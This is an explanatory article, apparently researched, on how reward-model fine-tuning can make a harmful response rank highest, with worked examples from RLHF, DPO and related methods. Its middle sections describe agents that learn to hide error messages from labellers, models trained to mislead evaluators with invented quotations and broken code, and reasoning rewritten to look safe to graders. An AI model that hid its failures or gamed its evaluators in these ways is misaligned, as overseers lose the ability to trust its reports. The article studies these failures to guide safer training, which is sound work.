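# Why the highest-ranked response can still be harmful when a language model is fine-tuned with a reward model

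## How a reward model chooses what a language model learns

A language model first trained on very large amounts of text can continue almost any document but is an unreliable assistant, so developers train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Many requests, such as explaining a mortgage or comforting a friend, have no single correct response to train against. For these, developers use a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict how highly people would rate the response. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce responses that get high numbers. This family of methods is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revised in September 2026, still calls it a crucial tool for building the latest systems.

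This training selects responses that score higher than others to the same prompt, but outscoring them doesn't make a response safe. A harmful response is a caught harm if the reward model scores it as bad, and a missed harm if the reward model scores it as acceptable. A missed harm can rank highest, and the policy can then learn to produce it.

### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that much later work adapts. The team hired about 40 contractors as labellers to help build InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The labellers first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The team then sampled several responses to each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000, and the labellers ranked between four and nine responses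 at a time. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt with a label for the one that people preferred, so a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a single numerical output replacing the layer that predicts the next word.

Comparisons are popular partly because people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. But a comparison is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Then

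$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which they preferred y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser), the loss to minimise is

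$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives response A a reward of 2.0 and response B a reward of 0.5. With a difference of 1.5, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is about 82%. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.20 and training barely changes the scores. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.70 and the correction to the gap between the scores is about four and a half times as strong.

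If the two rewards were −8.0 and −9.5 instead, the difference would still be 1.5, so the prediction and the loss would not change. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether A is a good answer or only less bad than B. Ouyang and colleagues later shifted all rewards so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero, but an average over many prompts does not separate acceptable from unacceptable answers to any one prompt.

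The labels are also noisy. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste, and some may come from one labeller noticing a problem that another missed, but a preference label alone doesn't show which.

### Four ways to use the preferences

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the policy unchanged. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all and shows the user the one with the highest reward. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) report that responses from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters had an average reward of 0.77, which rose to 2.48 with the best of 8 and 3.43 with the best of 32. They also show that the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of N, so each further sample adds less, while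 the compute needed for each reply grows in proportion to N. The method can choose only among responses that the policy already produces.

Reward-ranked fine-tuning moves that selection into training, so the finished model needs to answer only once. Dong and colleagues' version, RAFT, repeats three steps. It samples K responses to each prompt in a batch (2,048 prompts in their experiments), scores them with the reward model and keeps the top response for each prompt, then fine-tunes the policy to imitate the responses it kept. The improved policy supplies the samples for the next round. With 32 samples per prompt, the average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.29, above the 1.87 that the same reward model gave to the answers people had preferred in the original dataset. RAFT uses the score only to choose which response to keep, so the policy imitates that response in the same way whether its reward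 was +4 or −4. Dong and colleagues partly address this weakness by recommending that developers monitor the selected samples.

Reinforcement learning uses the score itself as well as the order. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes responses that score better than expected more likely. Left to itself this process would chase reward wherever it led, so developers subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model:

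$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a response has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, and β is 0.1, the penalty on that response is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to reduce over-optimisation, in which the reward score rises while true quality or safety falls. However, the penalty depends only on distance from the starting model and has no term for harm, so if the starting model readily gave a harmful answer, the policy can keep giving it at the same rate without being penalised.

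Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, drops the separate reward model. They start from a known solution to the objective above. The policy that maximises it exactly gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponent makes this policy much more decisive than the people who labelled the data. Take responses A and B again, with their reward gap of 1.5, and let the starting model produce them equally often. Labellers would choose A 82% of the time. With β at 0.1 the ideal policy would favour A by a factor of e^15, more than three million to one. Rafailov and colleagues then turn the formula round and write the reward in terms of the policy, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences, that last term cancels, and what remains is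 a loss on the policy alone:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, with a larger effect when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training among DPO's advantages. But the preference labels act directly on the policy, so if the preferred response in a pair is harmful, the loss still favours it.

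### An answer about bleach

RRHF (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an early method, is a simple example of how a reward model chooses what a language model learns. The policy learns from several responses to each prompt, which may come from the policy itself, other models or people. A reward model scores the responses, and training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first, a ranking loss, compares the reward model's order with the order of the policy's average log probabilities per token (a word or piece of a word). It adds a penalty only when the policy gives the lower-scoring response of a pair the higher average. For example, if that response has an average of −0.9 and the higher-scoring one has −1.2, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. The second, an imitation loss, trains the policy to reproduce the top-scoring response word for word.

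Yuan and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with 7 billion parameters. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which people had chosen between two assistant responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the typical set-up, each prompt had six candidate responses, four sampled from the model and two from the dataset. The trained model's average reward was −1.02, close to the −0.95 average for the best response to each prompt in the training samples. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method in effect learns from best-of-N sampling, which means the policy learns to produce responses similar to those the reward model ranks highest.

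One of the paper's sample conversations is about laundry. The user wants whiter clothes, and the assistant has already recommended vinegar and repeated the advice when the user doubted it. The user then considers using Clorox as well. The RRHF-trained model replies that Clorox is fine too, explains that it is a brand of bleach, and suggests baking soda as another option, but gives no warning. The dataset's own response to the same message is that Clorox is more toxic and harmful than vinegar, which at least points towards caution but also doesn't mention the danger of combining the two.

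Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* explains that chlorine bleach gives off chlorine gas when mixed with an acid, and vinegar is an acid. Even low levels of the gas almost always irritate the eyes, nose and throat. Higher levels can cause pneumonia and fluid in the lungs, and very high levels can kill. Georgia Department of Public Health's *Dangerous Household Cleaning Combinations* specifically lists bleach with vinegar. *Cleaning and Disinfectant Chemical Exposures and Temporal Associations with COVID-19* (Chang, Schnall and colleagues, 2020) describes a woman who filled her sink with diluted bleach, vinegar and hot water to soak her groceries. She smelled chlorine and began to cough and wheeze, and an ambulance took her to hospital, where she recovered within hours.

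A single conversation is limited evidence. The model does not tell the user to mix the two products, and using them in separate washes, with a proper rinse between, would be harmless. Yuan and colleagues give no reward score for the answer, so nobody can check whether the reward model rated it above a safer one. They present their examples to compare the styles of different models and remark that RRHF's answers contain more detail, but they do not discuss the hazard. The conversation does show how ordinary a missed harm can look. The answer is polite and on topic, and its individual sentences are more or less accurate, although baking soda is not really a detergent. The danger is that the user might combine two pieces of advice given a few lines apart and mix the products.

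The reward model scored the human-preferred response higher on 68.49% of held-out test pairs, so it disagreed with the human label on nearly a third of them. Labellers often disagree among themselves, which makes this figure less concerning. Using data from the same source, Dong and colleagues reached higher accuracy, about 75% with a reward model of 3 billion parameters and nearly 82% with one of 13 billion. But accuracy is averaged over all pairs, so it doesn't show how accurately a reward model scores harmful responses. If one pair in a hundred depended on a chemical hazard, a reward model could get every such pair wrong and lose only one percentage point.

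In their limitations section, Yuan and colleagues accept that the reward model is a stand-in that may be too simple compared with human preference, and that "malicious or harmful" scores or ratings "may mislead the LLM to generate unsafe results." That wording suggests someone feeding in bad scores. But a reward model built in good faith would be enough to lead to the laundry answer if its training had never linked vinegar with bleach.

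### Three reasons a harmful response can come first

The explanations for a harmful winner call for different repairs, so it is worth keeping them apart.

Perhaps nobody labelled the harm. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when comparing responses for training, even if the user asked for something potentially harmful. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluation. Earlier in the project, the labellers had also marked responses as "potentially harmful", but this took too much guesswork about how people would use the text, so the team dropped the label. The team kept more specific labels, including one for harmful advice, but the reward model's loss uses only which response the labeller preferred. In a further experiment by Yuan and colleagues, ChatGPT scored the responses, and its instructions defined safety as whether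 the response "refuse[s] to answer sex or criminal queries". A question about laundry is neither, so an answer that overlooked the bleach could have earned full marks for safety. A reward model can fit labels like these perfectly and still miss the hazard, so using a larger model to fit them better would not fix the problem.

The highest-ranked response can also be harmful because every candidate is harmful. Suppose four responses score −4.0, −4.3, −5.1 and −6.0, and the reward model is right that all are harmful and the first is the least harmful. Best-of-N will show the user the first response, and RAFT and RRHF will train the policy to imitate it. PPO can also reinforce it, because PPO compares a response's reward with an estimate of the reward the policy usually gets on such a prompt. In DPO, it enters the data as the preferred response in a pair. A more accurate reward model would not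 help, because the ranking is already correct. The two printed answers to the Clorox message are a mild example, since neither warns against mixing and so no ranking of them could have taught the policy to give that warning.

The remaining possibility is that the labels covered the harm and the candidates included a safe response, but the reward model overrated a harmful one and ranked it first. Such errors matter more than their frequency suggests, because picking the highest-scoring candidate favors overrated responses, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain one. Suppose one response in a hundred is harmful and so overrated that it outscores any accurately scored response. Such a response wins about 4% of the time with 4 candidates per prompt and about 28% of the time with 32, although the reward model is equally accurate in both cases. Training on the winners then makes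 similar responses more common in the next round of samples. Yuan and colleagues saw a harmless version of this when they had the policy supply fresh samples as it trained. The reward rose quickly while the answers turned into friendly, empty pleasantries.

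## Collecting comparisons in which the risks are visible

A reward model learns about a hazard from pairs in which a labeller chose the safer response because of that hazard. Each such pair requires a prompt that raises the hazard, two responses that handle it differently, a labeller who notices the difference, and instructions that allow the labeller to choose on that basis. If any of these is missing, the preference data contain no information about the harm, and the reward model relies only on what it learned in earlier training.

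### How a harm drops out of the data

InstructGPT's comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. If a hazard comes up in one request in 100,000, a random sample of that size has a 72% chance of missing it, while a service that answers ten million requests a day will get about a hundred that involve it. Developers can add prompts about known dangers, but they first need a list of those dangers. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two safety classifiers, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, that sort text into 14 and 13 harm categories, such as violent crime and hate. The paper warns that no detector can find a kind of harm that its categories leave out. Prompts written from a list of dangers can likewise miss any danger that isn't on the list.

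A prompt that raises a hazard doesn't help if the labeller can't see the hazard. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often capable people miss errors under time pressure. Ten engineering and computing students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. They misjudged 31.3% of the model's programs even before the team trained it on a stand-in for human approval. Another 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. They were wrong 41 to 43% of the time on questions with two options.

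Labellers can agree on a mistake, so the common practice of checking labels by measuring agreement can miss errors. In the programming task, the evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between evaluators would have been only about 0.24. They were therefore largely making the same mistakes, and selecting labellers for agreement would have removed few of them.

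Real disagreement causes a different problem when the instructions mix helpfulness with harmlessness. Suppose half the labellers read the instructions as a request for the most useful answer and pick the harmful response in a pair 90% of the time. The other half put safety first and pick it 20% of the time. Overall the harmful response wins 55% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model fits that with a reward gap of 0.2 in favour of the harmful response. This gap reflects only the average, so it hides the strong objection from half the labellers. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy from the previous section would then produce the harmful response about seven times as often as the safe one, if the starting model produced them equally often.

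### Two audits of public safety data

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), the source of the laundry conversation, combines both aims. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of this dataset, reports that developers have used it to train more than 200 models. The auditors trained models on variations of the data, tested their safety, and found that the data can produce exaggerated safety behaviour (over-refusal) to a degree that differs between demographic groups. Data that combine the two aims can therefore leave a policy too cautious about some harmless requests without making it alert to an unfamiliar hazard.

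In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong labels in five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained classifier confidently disagrees with. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples (38.97%) in HH-RLHF and 1,702 of 118,251 (1.44%) in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labeled by both people and language models.

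These are estimates of suspicious labels rather than counts of confirmed mistakes, and the gap between the datasets may exaggerate the difference in quality. HH-RLHF records only which of two responses a person preferred, so a program that scores each response alone can wrongly flag a good response that lost to a better one. PKU-SafeRLHF also has ratings of how severe a harm is, which may be easier to predict than a preference. A low rate also doesn't show that the labels cover the risks. Cleanlab finds labels that conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data, so it would find no conflict if every labeller overlooked the chlorine gas.

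### When labellers see only part of what happened

When a model runs commands or browses the web, much of what it does is hidden from the labeller. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what a model learns from RLHF in that situation. They assume that labellers choose sensibly given what they believe, so any failure comes from the information the labellers are missing.

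Let s be the full sequence of events and G(s) its true value to the labeller, called the return. The labeller sees only an observation o = O(s), such as a log file. From it the labeller forms a belief B(s′ | o), a probability for each sequence s′ that might have happened, and values the observation at the average return under that belief:

$$V(o) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

Choices between two observations then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with V in place of the reward. If the developer trains a reward model in the usual way, which assumes the labellers saw everything, the model learns how good each sequence looks, G_obs(s) = V(O(s)), up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then raises the average of G_obs instead of G.

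To see what that does to the policy, write J(π) for a policy's average true return and J_obs(π) for its average apparent return. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which labellers overestimate what the policy did, counting zero wherever they don't, and let E⁻(π) be the same for underestimates. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)$$

If neither the policy that is truly best nor the one that looks best is best on both measures, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J. The left side is therefore larger for it, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. In the second, which they call overjustification, the policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They extend the result to DPO because it learns from the same judgements.

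Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. The agent can attempt the second installation with normal logging, attempt it with a command that hides error messages, or skip it. The numbers here are invented. The installation works half the time. With normal logging, success is worth 4 and failure −2. Hiding errors lowers either value by 1, because the user loses information, and skipping is worth 0. The labeller takes a success message at face value and scores it 4. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the labeller thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the step, and so values the log at 0.1 × (−3), or −0.3.

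| What the agent does | True average return | Average return as it looks to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 1 | 1 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 1.85 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.3 |

Training on these judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. When comparing two failures directly, the labeller would prefer the silent log to the visible error about 85% of the time, while someone who knew everything would prefer the visible error 73% of the time. Normal logging would look better to the labeller only if they thought a hidden failure was more than two-thirds likely. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their own version, and their simulated agents switched behaviour at the predicted point.

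Researchers have tried building the labeller's beliefs into the reward model. In four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, this found the best policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because the comparisons could not show how much the labeller would mind the agent suppressing errors. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had done so. The method also requires the developer to know what labellers believe, which can differ from person to person.

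### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

A labeller with three minutes to check an answer against a long passage is in a similar position, with the evidence available but no time to read it all. Wen and colleagues tested what training does in that case. For the reading task, they used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model against two reward models in turn. One imitated people's judgements of arguments for an answer, and the other was trained on general preferences from users of the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per dataset from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had produced each answer.

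| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it measures how convincing the errors were. After training, the reading model invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found persuasive, and the programming model wrote tangled, incorrect code that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, so they were not trying less hard.

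In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the original code and dispute how far the result applies to normal practice. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could not distinguish a correct answer from a plausible one. The code also cut the passage so short for the policy that 86 to 88% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, supplied the full passage to both the policy and the general-preference reward model, and had the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues had ended at about 50%.

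The criticism is serious, but Chandna and colleagues acknowledge gaps in it. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original decline. They found that roughly a third of the prompts in the programming task were also truncated, but did not retrain that model. They accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in production systems trained on user ratings.

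The size of the original effect is therefore an unreliable guide to well-run training. But a reward model that scores answers about a passage without having the passage is an accidental example of partial observation, and supplying the passage made answering correctly a much better way to earn reward. The practical lesson for a safety dataset is to check what information the labeller and the reward model each have before blaming the training method.

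### Judging answers after their consequences

Labellers can see the full text of a chat response but usually can't see what happens next, so one who reads the laundry conversation doesn't smell the chlorine. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they compare responses. A language model plays the user and acts on the advice, and another model call simulates what follows. The simulator's prompt can leave out the assistant's answer so that persuasive wording can't improve the predicted outcome.

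Their main test was a shopping assistant that could see the features and prices of three products. The simulated customer could not see the features, and saw the prices only in some versions of the test. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters supplied the feedback, and each advice task had 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. The team also measured whether the customer ended up with something useful. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable option was $400 scored 0.8.

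When evaluators judged right after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while true usefulness fell below zero. In one example, the assistant said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. When evaluators saw simulated outcomes before judging, both measures rose, and the assistant said that no television matched. Liang and colleagues also report gains in usefulness and satisfaction in a study with human participants. The experiment suits their method because a table of product features is enough to determine whether a purchase was good. To expose a chemical hazard, the simulator would have to predict that bleach and vinegar react. Otherwise it would show white laundry and no harm, and the evaluator would approve.

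### Repairs and what they cost

Better labels help most directly. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead of the stand-in for approval, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. But such labels usually come from groups of experts with no time limit, which they consider too expensive for large-scale training. They paid up to $9 for a correct ten-minute judgement of a program. At that rate, one judgement for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would cost nearly $300,000, so it makes sense to use specialists only for subjects where ordinary labellers are likely to miss something.

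Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately look for prompts that produce harm, adds cases that random sampling would rarely find. The collection that Kakkar and colleagues drew on includes openly harmful requests and adversarial prompts. Of its 4,358 records of model reasoning, 46% were labeled harmful or partly harmful. Red-teaming also skews the sample toward dangers that red-teamers can already imagine, and a policy trained on a subject mostly through hostile prompts may learn to refuse the subject altogether.

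Asking annotators about harm separately from preference records the reason for a choice and any hazard that both responses share. InstructGPT's team had to drop its "potentially harmful" label, so the question should be more specific. Kakkar and colleagues had annotators put each sentence of a model's reasoning into one of 16 defined categories. Two groups of four reached agreement of 0.74 and 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These eight annotators had passed a screening test taken by 12 candidates, and the agreement figures cover 691 sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set of 56,931 sentences for $22.38. Its overall mix of labels was close to the human one, but that doesn't show that its individual labels are right.

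Other methods work on the labels a developer already has. SelectiveRM, a method by Pan and colleagues, compares each label with the scores the reward model gives to responses of similar meaning, and leaves the labels that fit worst out of training. In a test on PKU-SafeRLHF with deliberately flipped labels, the reward model's mean squared error on clean test data fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057. A policy with 7 billion parameters trained on the improved rewards scored 0.745 instead of 0.727 on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, and 0.268 instead of 0.217 on FFT, another safety test, with a language model as judge in both. These gains are modest, and they depend on correct labels fitting the pattern. If only one labeller in twenty knows about chlorine gas, that labeller's choices will look wrong, and the method could discard the only useful labels on the subject.

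Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look inside the reward model for suspect pairs. They first train a reward model on about 102,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and another dataset, WildGuardMix. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the reward model's internal activity using a few features at a time from a set of 16,384. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. For feature i, they add up its activity over all the preferred responses, h⁺, and over all the rejected ones, h⁻, and compute

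$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+} + h_i^{-} + C}$$

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With totals of 900 and 300 and C at 600, the score is 0.33. GPT-4o then rates the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and the team keeps the 32 with top marks. A pair scores highly if its preferred response shows more of the safe features and fewer of the unsafe ones, per token, than its rejected response. The lowest-scoring pairs are the suspects, and Shi and colleagues remove them and train a new reward model.

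They report that this improves the reward model's safety score. Reversing the labels on a small share of the highest-scoring pairs sharply lowered the safety score and left ordinary chat scores almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the method finds the pairs that matter for safety. The method should help catch cases where a labeller preferred a recognisably dangerous answer. It is much less likely to reveal a hazard that labellers never noticed, because it selects features by how they differ between preferred and rejected responses, and an unnoticed hazard may be equally common in both.

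### Should graders see the model's reasoning?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a grader can see more of how they reached the answer. Kakkar and colleagues argue for evaluating that reasoning step by step. They studied 1,018 cases in which four openly available models reasoned their way towards helping with a harmful request. The steps included overriding an initial refusal, assigning the user a benign motive and breaking the task into parts. They object to scoring only the final answer because safe and unsafe reasoning can end in answers that look similarly safe, and would then receive similar rewards. Evaluating the steps also shows where a failure began, and could let a developer interrupt it before the harmful answer is complete.

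In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI does the opposite during reinforcement learning and hides reasoning from automated graders. Kakkar and colleagues themselves provide part of a good argument for this. They observe that reasoning is under weaker safety constraints than final answers, so it often exposes behaviour that training on answers suppresses. Once graders score the reasoning, the policy can earn reward by writing reasoning that looks harmless, whether or not its conduct improves, and developers may lose their best way of seeing the problem. The analysis by Lang and colleagues doesn't remove this worry, because it assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment and leaves aside systems that report on their own work. That assumption suits an installation log, which the computer produces, better than it suits reasoning, which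 the policy writes itself.

Graders would also have to interpret the reasoning correctly. "This activity is illegal" may lead to a refusal, or it may be a token warning before harmful instructions. Kakkar and colleagues found that existing monitors performed much worse as the categories became finer, although fine-tuning the monitors helped substantially. Those experiments tested detection, so they don't establish what a policy would learn if step scores became its reward.

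The two positions are partly compatible, because a developer can keep reasoning out of the reward and still have a monitor read it. This preserves most of the diagnostic value Kakkar and colleagues want, but it doesn't directly penalise an unsafe step that leads to a safe answer. Until someone shows that training on step scores makes policies safer rather than better at sounding safe, keeping the monitor separate from the reward seems more cautious.

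## Recording when no response is acceptable

A labeller who recognises that both responses are harmful usually has no way to report it, because the task allows only a choice between them. The choice enters the data as a win for the less harmful response, which looks the same as a win for a good answer over a mediocre one.

### Why a ranking has no zero point

Adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to every reward leaves all the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged, so collecting more comparisons can't reveal c(x). Because c(x) can differ between prompts, a single cut-off score for acceptable responses is also unreliable. A score of 2 might belong to a good answer about mortgages and a dangerous one about laundry. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value.

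Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns when the winner of each pair is the best of N samples. If the loser is a separate random sample and no single response is very common, their result implies a reward of roughly log(N·q^(N−1)) + c(x), where q is the share of the model's responses to that prompt that the response beats, and c(x) depends only on the prompt. With N = 4, the best response gets 1.39 and one that beats half the others gets −0.69, before adding c(x). These figures are the same whether all the responses to the prompt are safe or all are harmful.

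The constant also doesn't affect the ideal policy, because it multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor. In DPO, it becomes part of the prompt-only term that cancels in the loss, as *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) shows in full.

Finding the zero point doesn't by itself make the policy safer. A developer could learn that every likely response to a prompt falls below it, run the same optimisation and get the same policy, since the policy's probabilities must still add up to one. The zero point helps only if the developer uses it to decide, for example, whether to show a response, train on the prompt, or bring in a response from elsewhere.

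### Pairs in which both responses are harmful

Safety datasets contain many pairs with no acceptable response because their prompts often ask for something harmful. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge each response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. It rated 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. The team wanted only pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser, so it had to discard at least that share. Kumar and colleagues describe the dataset's safety labels as effectively inverted, but this overstates the result, because the preferred response may still be the less harmful one. The percentage also depends on how one model classifies responses. Even so, it shows that assuming a preferred response is safe is risky.

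Labelling rules help produce these pairs. The instructions for *BeaverTails* (2023), another safety dataset, require annotators to rank every unsafe answer below every safe one, but a ranking of three unsafe answers looks the same as a ranking of three safe ones. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) uses a language model as the labeller and tells it that both answers may be harmful but that it must still pick one. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for models that read images as well as text, has nine candidate responses for each of 53,101 queries, and the highest-scoring candidate always becomes the preferred response.

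What DPO learns from two harmful responses is surprisingly open. Suppose a policy can give one of three answers to a prompt: harmful answer A, which the labeller preferred, harmful answer B, or a safe answer. With β at 0.1, these are the starting point and two possible results of training on the pair:

| | Harmful A | Harmful B | Safe answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.69 |
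| More harm | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.59 |
| Less harm | 3.6% | 0.4% | 96% | 0.59 |

The loss is the same for both results because A is nine times as likely as B in each, even though the policy gives a harmful answer 90% of the time in one and 4% of the time in the other. The loss has no term for the safe answer because that answer isn't in the pair.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, explain that losses of this kind depend only on the relative log probabilities of the two responses, and that training often makes the preferred response less likely too. The preferred response's probability fell sharply when they trained a Gemma-2 model with DPO. This drop would be welcome if the preferred response is harmful, but the probability can shift to other harmful responses as easily as to a safe one.

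Their results also suggest that harmful winners do less damage than one might expect from this argument. They trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO was among the best methods at resisting harmful requests, but it also increased over-refusal and lowered answer quality. A policy that learns to prefer less harmful answers may continue in that direction until it refuses. They also tested SafeDPO, which uses safety labels for each response. It swaps the two responses if only the preferred one is unsafe and discards the pair if both are. SafeDPO resisted harmful requests about as well as DPO and had similar side effects. It also adds a safety margin to the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding pairs.

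*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a preliminary experiment in which adding PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses made a safety reward model perform worse on the team's own test set. The team therefore kept only the 51,166 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Because the experiment added both kinds of pairs, the pairs with two unsafe responses may not have caused the decline.

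Like PPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can reinforce the least harmful of several harmful responses. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The four harmful responses from the first section have rewards of −4.0, −4.3, −5.1 and −6.0, which average −4.85, so GRPO makes the first two more likely. *CoRPO* (2025) describes this problem for incorrect answers and argues that a failed response should never be reinforced. To apply that rule to harm, a developer needs to know which rewards count as failures.

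Scoring every harmful response 0 and every safe one 1 would separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. But if all the responses are harmful, every reward equals the average and GRPO makes no update, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes. *EFRame* (2025) points out that if the reward also includes something minor, such as a bonus for brevity, that bonus determines which responses are reinforced when the main scores are tied. The policy could then learn to give the shortest harmful response.

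### Letting labellers reject every candidate

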